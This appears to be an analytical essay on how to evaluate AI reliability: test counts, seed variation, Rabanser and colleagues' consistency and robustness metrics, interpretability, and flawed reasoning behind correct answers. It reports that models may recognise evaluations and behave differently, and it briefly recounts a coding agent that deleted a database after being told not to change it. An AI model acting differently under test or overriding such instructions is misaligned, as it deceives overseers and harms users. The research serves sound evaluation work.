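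To support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the evaluator needs about 474,000 in total. A system that only just meets the target will nearly always fail at least once in 300,000 trials. To have a 90% chance of completing them all without a failure, a system would have to fail less than once in about 2.8 million trials.

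The rule gives an upper limit, which is usually a poor estimate of the rate itself. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. Suppose a company tests each of ten components 300 times without a failure. If it adds up the ten limits of 1%, it will plan for a failure in one use out of ten, which is almost certainly too pessimistic. The paper recommends starting from an honest estimate based on everything already known.

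### Very high reliability

Some systems need failure rates so low that nobody could run enough tests to confirm them. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) discusses the requirement that critical equipment on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive. But a billion hours is about 114,000 years, and by the rule of three, showing that equipment meets the requirement would take three times as many hours of testing without a failure.

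Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone with no prior view of a program's failure rate should expect after it has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. If that ignorance is represented as they propose, the chance that the program runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

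They admit that total ignorance is unrealistic, so they also work out what an observer would have to believe before the test. In one of their examples, she wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has a 50% chance of running for another million hours without one. To reach that conclusion, she must have put the chance at about 46% before the test. The test raised her estimate by only about four percentage points, so nearly all her confidence came from what she already believed.

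She might have based it on how the developers built the program. But Littlewood and Strigini find this evidence weak too. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects, an observer who began with no view should put its chance of succeeding on the next at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is only 92%, and the formula assumes that the new project is just like the old ones. So we can't conclude, just because testing has limits, that evidence about the process can make up for them.

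Fixing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns, because common faults tend to show up first. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini still defend the argument but deny that it sets one numerical limit for all software. Faster computers have made long simulated tests much easier to run, so the larger doubt is whether the test equipment works properly and the checker that marks the results can be trusted.

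Language models' answers are often hard to mark, so a checker may miss some failures. If it misses one in five at random, a clean record of *n* trials supports an upper limit of 3.75/*n* on the failure rate instead of 3/*n*, which is a small loss. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, such as a plausible false citation, the evaluator can't learn how often that kind occurs, even from a billion clean trials.

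But many AI systems need far less reliability than an airliner. For a failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000, a developer needs 3,000 trials without a failure, which is often feasible.

### Comparing explanations of the same record

An evaluator can also use outcomes to find out which process produced them. Suppose a model answering yes/no questions is equally likely to be using a method that is right 90% of the time or guessing, which is right 50% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies the odds that the model is using the reliable method by the ratio of that answer's probability under the method to its probability under guessing. One correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises the probability of the reliable method from 50% to 64%. Ten correct answers in a row multiply the odds by 1.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 357, which raises the probability to 99.7%. Nine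 right and one wrong would still raise it to about 97.5%.

After the ten correct answers, the evaluator should expect the model to be right about 89.9% of the time on further questions of this kind. If someone then inspected the model and proved it was using the reliable method, the forecast would rise only to 90%. Philosophers would say that the record very nearly *screens off* the process, meaning that once we know the record, learning about the process barely improves our prediction of the next result.

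An evaluator may not know whether she is testing system A, which can solve 90% of the questions, or system C, which follows a cue that matches the right answer 90% of the time. A correct answer multiplies the odds of A against C by 0.9/0.9 and a wrong one by 0.1/0.1, so neither changes the odds. If she begins by thinking A and C equally likely, she will still think so after a million questions.

Now suppose she wants to use the system where question length has nothing to do with the answer. A would still be right 90% of the time, but C would be right only half the time. Her forecast is the average, 70%, and no number of further tests of the original kind will change it. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), a paper on training models with ambiguous data, makes the general point that held-out cases from the training distribution can't distinguish between functions that are all nearly optimal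 on it.

Evidence about the process would help here. Suppose an inspection flags 80% of systems that use such a cue and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If the inspection doesn't flag this system, the probability of A rises to 82% and the forecast to about 83%. If it does, the forecast falls to about 54%.

The original test results also contain evidence that the total score leaves out. C's ten mistakes fall on exactly the ten questions where the cue points the wrong way. If A's mistakes had nothing to do with the cue, the chance that they would fall on those same ten questions is about 1 in 17 trillion. An evaluator could therefore identify C from one run of the test, without looking inside it, but only if she suspected the cue and so had a reason to sort the questions by length.

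### Equal scores, different models

Developers can face this problem even when they know exactly how they trained a model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out cases but may behave differently elsewhere (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

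Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the classifiers' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers pixelated the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the original photographs gave little indication of how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

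The Covid x-ray networks had a different problem. The shortcut predicted the diagnosis in their training data, so most networks trained on that data would probably learn it. With underspecification, the same training may produce one model that works in new conditions and another that doesn't, and the developer can't tell from the usual test which is which.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease. Performance varied more between the networks on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the smaller number of those pictures didn't easily explain the extra variation. The evidence from skin-disease classifiers was weaker, because only one of the four skin types the researchers checked showed variation that was hard to attribute to chance.

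Other researchers have found a closer link between ordinary test scores and performance elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports strong correlations between the two under many changes of distribution, but also clear counterexamples. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests based on realistic changes, generally gives developers training data from several sources and a separate set of shifted cases for choosing a model. Excluding two datasets with small test groups, the standard deviation across repeated training runs was 2.6 points under changed conditions and 2.0 under the original ones, a much smaller gap than D'Amour and colleagues found.

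These results are compatible. A classifier that scores 90% on the ordinary test will usually still beat one that scores 60% when both face new conditions, so the test is useful for telling good models from bad ones. It is much less useful for choosing among models whose scores differ by less than a point. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, ordinary validation scores are not a reliable way to select a model for new conditions.

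Recent work still finds that the random seed has large effects. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies networks for which a computer can prove that small changes to an input won't change the answer. It tests whether seeds that did well on one set of images also did well on a second. They did for handwritten digits, but for a dataset called Mars Frost the correlation between results on the two sets was as low as 0.31. A developer who chose the best seed on the first set could easily have chosen one that did well there by luck.

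Language models can also vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that trained a model to reason in Greek and differed only in the random seed. All three resulting models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, and accuracy also differed. The comparison invalidated five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. Because accuracy differed, this example doesn't show that models with equal scores can behave differently.

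### When a model recognises the test

The held-out guarantee depends on a system treating a test case as it would treat the same case in use. Unlike a thermometer, a language model may detect signs of testing and respond differently.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can pick up these signs. In *EvalDetectBench*, they asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of ordinary use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

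The models were asked to classify each record, so the results show what they can recognise, not how often they consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues also did not test whether recognition changes behaviour. Their records of ordinary use came from public sources and may not resemble any company's real traffic.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on two successive models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who relied on those mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

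Evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that writing about being tested had little effect on the answers of several openly available reasoning models, but Aranguri and Bloom found that it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Anthropic judged the effects on its own model, Claude Opus 4.8, to be modest. Still, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

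Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails when it does. If it passes 300,000 trials, only about 30,000 of them are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate in use is then 1 in 10,000, rather than 1 in 100,000. If it recognised every test, the trials would set no limit. This is a worst case, but an evaluator can't rule it out by counting passes.

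### Would broader tests be enough?

One could reply that this shows only that evaluators should test outcomes more widely. D'Amour and colleagues found the differences between their classifiers by scoring answers, without examining the computation. They describe tests that compare subgroups, change the distribution, or alter one feature of an input to see whether the answer changes, and all of these are outcome tests. In the example of A and C, ten correct answers in a row where question length is irrelevant would raise the probability of A from 50% to 99.7% without any inspection.

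Wider testing can also make rare failures easier to find. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend concentrating tests on the conditions where failures are most likely or most serious, since random tests may rarely include them. Suppose a software fault arises in one use out of 10,000, and an agent mishandles it half the time. An evaluator would need about 60,000 random trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If she deliberately caused the fault, five trials would be enough.

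The reply is right whenever the evaluator knows which conditions matter and can reproduce them. Otherwise, there may be too many conditions to test. If cases can differ in 20 ways, each with two options, there are more than a million combinations, and showing a failure rate below 1% in every one would take over 300 million trials without a failure. In practice, she has to choose which conditions to test. Evidence about the process can help her choose, as the saliency maps did when they highlighted the side markers on the x-rays. She can then score outcomes to test whether the feature she suspects makes a difference.

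Wider tests won't help much if the model recognises them as tests. The evaluator could observe the model in real use instead, but its failures may harm people before she has counted enough of them. If the model will face conditions that don't exist yet, such as a new disease, she has no outcomes under those conditions to score and must rely partly on what she knows about how it works.

Each update also requires more testing. Pan and colleagues want developers to retest whatever the update affects. A developer who understands how the parts interact may be able to repeat only a few thousand trials, but one who knows only that the old version passed 300,000 has no good way to decide which to leave out.

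## Measuring a process by repetition, variation and inspection

An evaluator can learn a lot about a process from outside by giving a system the same task again or by changing something about the task that shouldn't matter. Rabanser and colleagues built twelve metrics, many of them based on these two methods. They took their categories from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers assess reliability separately from average performance. The metrics cover whether the system does the same thing each time (consistency), whether it copes with small changes (robustness), whether its stated confidence matches its results (predictability), and how often and how badly it breaks rules (safety).

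### The same task five times

When an agent attempts a task *k* times, evaluators can report pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all of them do. Systems A and C always get the same 90 questions right, so both figures are 0.90 for any *k*. System B has a 0.9 chance of getting each question right on each attempt, so its pass@5 is 1 − 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 0.99999, and its pass^5 is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59.

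The right figure to use depends on whether anyone can pick out the successful attempts. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can run a coding agent five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 is the relevant figure. An airline whose agent pays out refunds needs every run to be right, so it should use pass^5.

A low pass^5 doesn't always mean that a system is erratic. A system that always solves the same 59 questions and never solves the other 41 would also have a pass^5 of 0.59, though its results never vary. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure *outcome consistency* separately. They run each task five times, take the share of successful runs, *p̂*, and score the task as

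(2*p̂* − 1)<sup>2</sup>

A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. In one example, an airline agent approves a refund in three runs out of five and refuses the identical request in the other two. That task would score only 0.04. The overall score is the average across tasks.

With unlimited runs, A and C would score 1.00 and B would score (1.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.64. Five runs overstate B's consistency. B will get all five right on about 59% of the questions, and each of those counts as perfectly consistent, so its score will average 0.71. A system that answered by tossing a coin would average 0.20, although its true consistency is zero. An evaluator can remove this bias by multiplying the average score by five, subtracting one and dividing by four, which gives B 0.64.

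Princeton University's *Methodology* sets out an earlier, harsher formula. It divided the sample variance of the five results by *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) and subtracted the answer from 1. When five success-or-failure results don't all agree, their sample variance is always 5/4 of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*). Every task with mixed results therefore scored about −0.25, which the method raised to 0. The overall score was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

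*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an early version of the study, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% across 14 models. If they used the formula as written, the least consistent model gave mixed results on about 70% of the tasks. The newer formula would give somewhat higher figures for the same runs, because a task with four successes out of five now scores 0.36.

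An agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent, so a high consistency score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent performs well. An agent can also become less consistent as it improves. If its chance of success on each task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to zero.

### Comparing the routes

Two successful runs may reach the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that fulfils orders, sometimes checking the stock before charging the customer's card and sometimes charging the card first. Both routes complete the order, but if something interrupts the agent halfway, only the second can leave a customer charged for an item that is out of stock.

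They measure this *trajectory consistency* in two ways. One compares how often each type of action occurs, whatever the order. If *P* and *Q* are the proportions of each type of action in two runs, and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, the difference between the runs is

½KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½KL(*Q*‖*M*)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another. With logarithms to base 2, this is 0 when the proportions match and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common. Averaging over all pairs of runs and subtracting from 1 gives the score.

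The other measure compares sequences by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer one, and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose one run checks the stock, charges the card and sends a confirmation, while another charges the card, checks the stock and sends a confirmation. The pair scores 1 on the first measure because the proportions match exactly, but only ⅓ on this one because turning one sequence into the other takes two changes and each has three steps.

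Princeton University's trajectory consistency metric compares only successful runs, since failed runs may differ for many reasons. This makes it one of the few metrics in the set that can distinguish between correct results. But it compares runs with each other and not with a standard of good work, so an agent that skipped the same essential check every time would score 1.

*Resource consistency* measures how consistent an agent's use of resources such as money, time and tool calls is across runs. The evaluator divides each resource's standard deviation across runs by its mean, averages these ratios and takes the exponential of minus the average. If every resource's standard deviation is half its mean, the score is *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 0.61. This consistency matters to a company that has to budget for an agent, even if all the agent's answers are right.

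### Changing what shouldn't matter

Repetition can't separate C from A, so the evaluator has to change the questions. When their length no longer predicts the answer, A still gets 90% right and C falls to 50%. If she instead makes every long question short and every short one long, C gets only 10% right, because it now gets wrong the 90 questions it used to get right.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy after a change by accuracy before it, capping the score at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The table shows what we can learn about the three systems from each measure.

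| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@5 | 0.90 | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| pass^5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy when length is irrelevant | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Robustness to that change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The changes in the study were more general, because Rabanser and colleagues weren't looking for one particular cue. They made three kinds:

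- For *prompt robustness*, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- For *environment robustness*, they changed the format of data and tools without changing the content. A field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", for example, and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.
- For *fault robustness*, they made tools time out or return errors.

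Paraphrasing might well catch C, since rewriting a question usually changes its length. It wouldn't catch a system that relied on a question's topic, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the topic. Paraphrases also aren't always equivalent to the original. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a paraphrase of it names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital.

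The fault test was also easier than it sounds. The researchers set a 20% chance of a fault on each tool call, but in their published pseudocode the software that injects the fault then retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in about one case in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105), so only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. If the experiments followed that code, an agent that made ten calls per task would meet a fault in fewer than one task in five. This may partly explain why most models scored close to 1.

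The ratio also compares only totals. If a change of wording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the agent still gets a perfect robustness score. To catch this, an evaluator has to compare results task by task.

### Stated confidence

A user who knows which answers are doubtful can check those and accept the rest. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used self-reports because ordinary users of commercial models cannot see the models' internal numbers.

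To measure *calibration*, the evaluator sorts the tasks into ten groups by stated confidence. In each group she takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of tasks that succeeded. She weights the gaps by the size of the groups, adds them up and subtracts the total from 1:

1 − Σ (*n<sub>b</sub>*/*N*) |accuracy<sub>*b*</sub> − confidence<sub>*b*</sub>|

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of tasks in group *b* and *N* is the total number of tasks. If an agent claims 90% confidence on every task but succeeds on only 55%, its calibration is 0.65.

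Good calibration isn't enough to make confidence useful. Suppose A reports 90% confidence on all 100 questions and gets 90 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify the ten wrong answers. *Discrimination* is how well stated confidence separates successes from failures, measured by AUC. A's AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

For their overall predictability score, Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. They calculate it as 1 minus the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. System A would score 0.91. A system that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is equally well calibrated and discriminates equally badly, but it would score only 0.75. So this part of the reliability score rises with accuracy, even when calibration and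 discrimination don't improve.

### Rules and harm

To measure safety, GPT-4o checked the record of each run for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or access to an account without proof of identity. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a grave one as 1. If an agent commits a minor violation in two tasks out of 100 and a grave one in two others, the average severity is 0.625 and the safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.625 = 0.975.

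That score is very high for an agent that did something seriously wrong in one task out of 50. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this kind of reason, and recommend treating it as a hard limit. Their score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on tasks from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the rest.

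Accuracy rose steadily across model releases, but reliability rose much less. The gains in reliability were moderate on τ-bench and small on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier, whereas agents on GAIA use the open web.

Agents often failed on a second attempt at tasks they had solved before. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Paraphrasing hurt some models badly, especially on GAIA, but nearly all coped with faults and format changes. Calibration improved in newer models, but discrimination on GAIA stagnated or got worse. On τ-bench, users could not tell from most models' stated confidence which tasks had gone wrong, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

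Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same company. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models may have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. That is plausible, but smaller models may also score higher because they fail more consistently. A small model that always fails a hard task scores 1 for outcome consistency, while a large one that sometimes solves it scores lower. The researchers mention consistent failure as a likely reason why some models were more consistent on harder tasks. Comparing models only on tasks that both solve at least once would help to separate the two explanations.

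The same problem affects the main finding. If newer models have gone from never solving some tasks to solving them half the time, their outcome consistency will have fallen because they improved. The Brier score, by contrast, rises with accuracy. The gap between accuracy and reliability is probably real, since the results on paraphrasing and discrimination don't depend on this arithmetic, but its size depends a good deal on the choice of formulas.

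The study has other limits. It used only 26 τ-bench tasks, so each one counts for nearly four percentage points. The researchers used one harness for each benchmark, and another might give different results. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever they could. Users often set it higher, so agents in use may be less consistent than the ones tested.

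It is also unclear how well the metrics predict incidents. In 2024, a New York City chatbot gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question, and in July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database after being told not to change it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that measuring outcome consistency would have revealed the chatbot's problem, and that tests of harm and paraphrasing would have revealed the coding agent's. But they matched the metrics to the incidents afterwards. A stronger test would score many agents before release and check whether the low scorers caused more incidents than their accuracy alone would predict.

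### Is this measuring the process?

Four of the twelve metrics (outcome consistency and the three robustness ratios) depend only on whether the agent's answers were right. Three more compare those answers with the agent's stated confidence. Only the other five, which concern trajectories, resources and broken rules, need a record of what the agent did. Two of those five belong to safety, which the overall score leaves out. By my arithmetic, the trajectory and resource metrics together make up two ninths of the overall score.

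So the suite mostly collects more outcomes under more conditions. That isn't a defect on the evidential reading, since the natural way to measure a tendency is to observe a range of cases. In *New Paper*, Rabanser and colleagues say that accuracy concerns the rate of failures and reliability concerns their nature. An evaluator can learn that failures are random, or that they occur when the wording changes, without knowing anything about the computation behind them.

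Engineers normally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that, for AI agents, nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what range of tasks to expect or what the operating conditions are. They offer their metrics as a practical start while others work on those definitions.

Pan and colleagues want a stricter standard, under which reasoning is reliable only if its steps are sound, rest on checked sources, cover what the task requires and don't contradict each other from one run to the next. They count a correct answer after an invalid argument as a failure. If an agent notices a gap in its argument and asks for human help, they count that as a success, though it would probably be scored as wrong on an outcome metric. None of the twelve metrics measures whether an argument is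 sound, so an evaluator who accepts this standard needs other methods as well.

### Two objections

As long as agents make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways, as A and B do. Perhaps nobody will need to measure reliability separately if models become accurate enough, since a system that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect systems but say that current agents are far from perfect and that people keep inventing harder tasks.

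Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working alone where the stakes are high need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of their failures stops mattering. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would fail ten times a day at the lower figure and once every ten days at the higher. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for this, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. Extending the recent trend in a straight line would instead take reliability to 100% in about three years.

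The objection is stronger for some systems than for others. If B's accuracy rose from 90% to 99% on every question, its outcome consistency would rise from 0.64 to 0.96 without anyone working on consistency. C's accuracy on the original questions could also rise to 99% if its developers found a better cue, but C would be as fragile as before.

Someone could also object that consistency isn't always desirable. People who use a model to brainstorm don't want the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries different routes may get past obstacles that stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight the metrics or leave out those that don't suit their purpose.

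This is sensible, but it weakens the case for a single overall score. B's low consistency is a disadvantage for an airline but hardly matters to a programmer who can test each attempt. An equal-weighted average would rank B below A for both. It seems better to publish the separate scores and let users weight them.

### Looking inside the model

Looking at how a system works might suggest a factor to test, such as question length, that an evaluator hadn't thought of. LIME, a tool that *Beyond transparency* describes, explains a single prediction by building a much simpler model that imitates the original for similar inputs. If a program predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and a headache as evidence for the prediction and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME works with any classifier because it needs only inputs and outputs, so it is really a variation test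 with summarised results rather than an inspection of how the system works.

Other researchers examine the network itself. Grote and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability, an approach that uses systematic experiments, a practice borrowed from neuroscience, to find the mechanisms behind a decision. A network turns a question into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step into an answer. A researcher studying C might look for a pattern in those numbers that varies with the length of the question.

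Finding the pattern wouldn't prove much, since a network can register a feature without using it. To find out whether C uses it, the researcher has to intervene by running C on a long question and replacing the pattern for length with the one from a short question, while leaving all the other numbers alone. If C's answer changes, the pattern helps produce the answer. The same swap would leave A's answer unchanged, even if A's numbers also recorded the length. The test of the Covid networks that swapped side markers between x-rays used similar logic, but changed the picture instead of the computation.

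Interventions can give misleading results. Suppose C stores the length twice, each time as +1 for a long question and −1 for a short one, and answers yes if the sum is above zero. The researcher finds one of these numbers and sets it to zero. For a long question the sum falls from 2 to 1, so C still answers yes, and she may conclude that length makes no difference. She would have to find and change both numbers to see the effect. A swap can also change too much. If the pattern she moves carries information about topic as well as length, a changed answer doesn't show which mattered.

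An account of a mechanism may also be accurate but incomplete. Suppose a researcher's description of a medical model correctly predicts 95% of its answers. A hospital would learn a lot from it about how the model usually works. But if the hospital can accept only one failure in 1,000 answers, the description may not be enough, because it fails to predict 50 in every 1,000, and those could include all the dangerous ones.

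For these reasons, finding a fault is usually stronger evidence than not finding one. Suppose an inspection detects cues like C's in 40% of the systems that use them and never raises a false alarm, and the evaluator initially thinks A and C are equally likely. If the inspection finds such a cue, she knows the system is C. If it finds nothing, the probability that the system is A rises only from 50% to about 63%.

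### Is inspection necessary?

Grote and colleagues consider whether asking about a model's internal workings is a "red herring", as computational reliabilism implies. On that view, explanations would be at most an extra check on whether the results are plausible. The philosopher Maya Krishnan also argues that people can justify using a model without making it transparent, though she makes exceptions for scientific discovery and public trust.

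Grote and colleagues question the exception for discovery. If a model suggests a hypothesis, scientists have to test it by other means anyway, so it doesn't matter how the model came up with it. This seems right, and it applies wherever somebody can check each output before acting on it. Inspecting the coding agent would add little for the programmer with a thorough set of tests.

The philosopher Eamon Duede thinks opacity is a more serious obstacle. He argues that we can't assess a neural network's procedure as we can a scientific instrument's, because nobody has access to its high-level rules. He also argues that we can't assess the network as we assess a human expert. He concludes that we need a new concept of reliability for such systems. Grote and colleagues note that he doesn't describe this concept, apart from calling for better interpretation tools.

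Evaluators can use inspection to decide what to test, so they don't have to side entirely with either view. Someone who discovered that the husky classifier relied on snow could confirm it by testing the classifier on photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass. Grote and colleagues mention a proposal to judge models by their adequacy for a particular purpose, which would make internal reliability important for some uses and not for others.

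Many evaluators can't inspect a model themselves. The companies that sell the most capable models usually let outsiders send questions and receive answers but not see the internal numbers, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. A hospital could ask the developer to inspect the model, but it would then depend on a report from a company that wants to sell the model.

Inspection tools need testing too. Computer scientists have shown that people can deliberately fool some leading explanation methods, so a developer could in principle build a model that uses surnames and make the tool report income instead. Grote and colleagues cite David Watson's suggestion that researchers borrow the idea of severe testing from the philosophy of statistics. A claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false.

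An evaluator could apply that idea by training some models to rely on a known cue and others not to, then giving them to inspectors who don't know which are which. If the inspectors find the cue in 16 of 20 models that use it and wrongly report it in two of 20 that don't, she has a rough estimate of how far to trust their reports. That estimate would be least reliable for commercial models much larger than the ones she trained, and for cues unlike any she planted.

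## Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Most evaluators can't inspect a model's network, but many can read the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the faulty reasoning they may find. A puzzle asks for the fewest weighings needed to identify a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Those sides wouldn't balance even if all four coins were genuine, so its later deductions had no basis. It still gave the correct answer, two weighings, which would get full marks on a metric that scores only the final answer.

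### How often it happens

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, studied two openly available reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models got 117 of 146 competition problems right. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then read those 117 solutions and found the reasoning sound in only 58 (49.6%). It was sound in 28 of 52 correct answers from a preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad, 30 of 52 from an online collection, and none of 13 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. With only 13 cases, the true rate for the last group could plausibly be as high as about 21%.

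Small language models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on school mathematics, science questions, and questions that require combining several facts. Three other language models scored each step of the reasoning. On average, the reasoning was flawed in 50% of Mistral's correct answers, 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's. The share ranged from 44% to 84% across individual combinations of model and task.

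Ye and colleagues found a lower rate in 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Anthropic's model Claude graded the solutions and marked the reasoning as flawed in 26% of those with correct answers.

The most recent study, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), tested much stronger models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the correct answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained an error. But only two of the 154 (1.3%) lacked a valid argument for the answer.

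The other 22 errors did little damage. In eight cases, the model abandoned the approach or later repaired the mistake, and seven errors were in side remarks. The remaining seven were calculation errors that didn't change the result. In one, the model included the same wrong factor twice, but the factor could only be 1 or −1, so the two copies cancelled out.

The two lucky successes were different. One question asked, among other things, whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly said that the mute lowers the frequency, but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many values of a certain quantity lie below 14. The model wrongly took two of the values to be exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below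 14, so the count was still right.

### Why the figures differ

The studies counted different things as flaws.

| Study | Share of correct answers with a flaw | What counted as a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 50% | Any step that doesn't follow, including gaps in the argument |
| Advani | 50–69% | An average step score below 0.8 |
| Ye and colleagues | 26% | Any flaw that Claude found |
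| Yeadon and colleagues | 16% | Any false statement, but not a missing derivation |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 1% | No valid argument for the answer |

A model might try a formula for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, see that it works, and give it as the general answer. If the formula is correct, Guo and colleagues would call this a solution by guessing, but Yeadon and colleagues might well find no error, because the model said nothing false. Guessing was the main fault in 34% of the flawed solutions Guo and colleagues collected. Their stricter rule suits olympiad problems, where contestants have to prove their answers. An engineer who only needs the formula would care more about whether it is correct.

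Advani's rule averages the scores of a solution's steps, so a long solution with a fatal mistake can pass while a short one with a harmless mistake fails. A wrong step scores 0, a partly flawed one 0.5 and a correct one 1. If the other steps are correct, one wrong step out of four gives an average of 0.75, which counts as flawed, but one out of ten gives 0.9, which doesn't.

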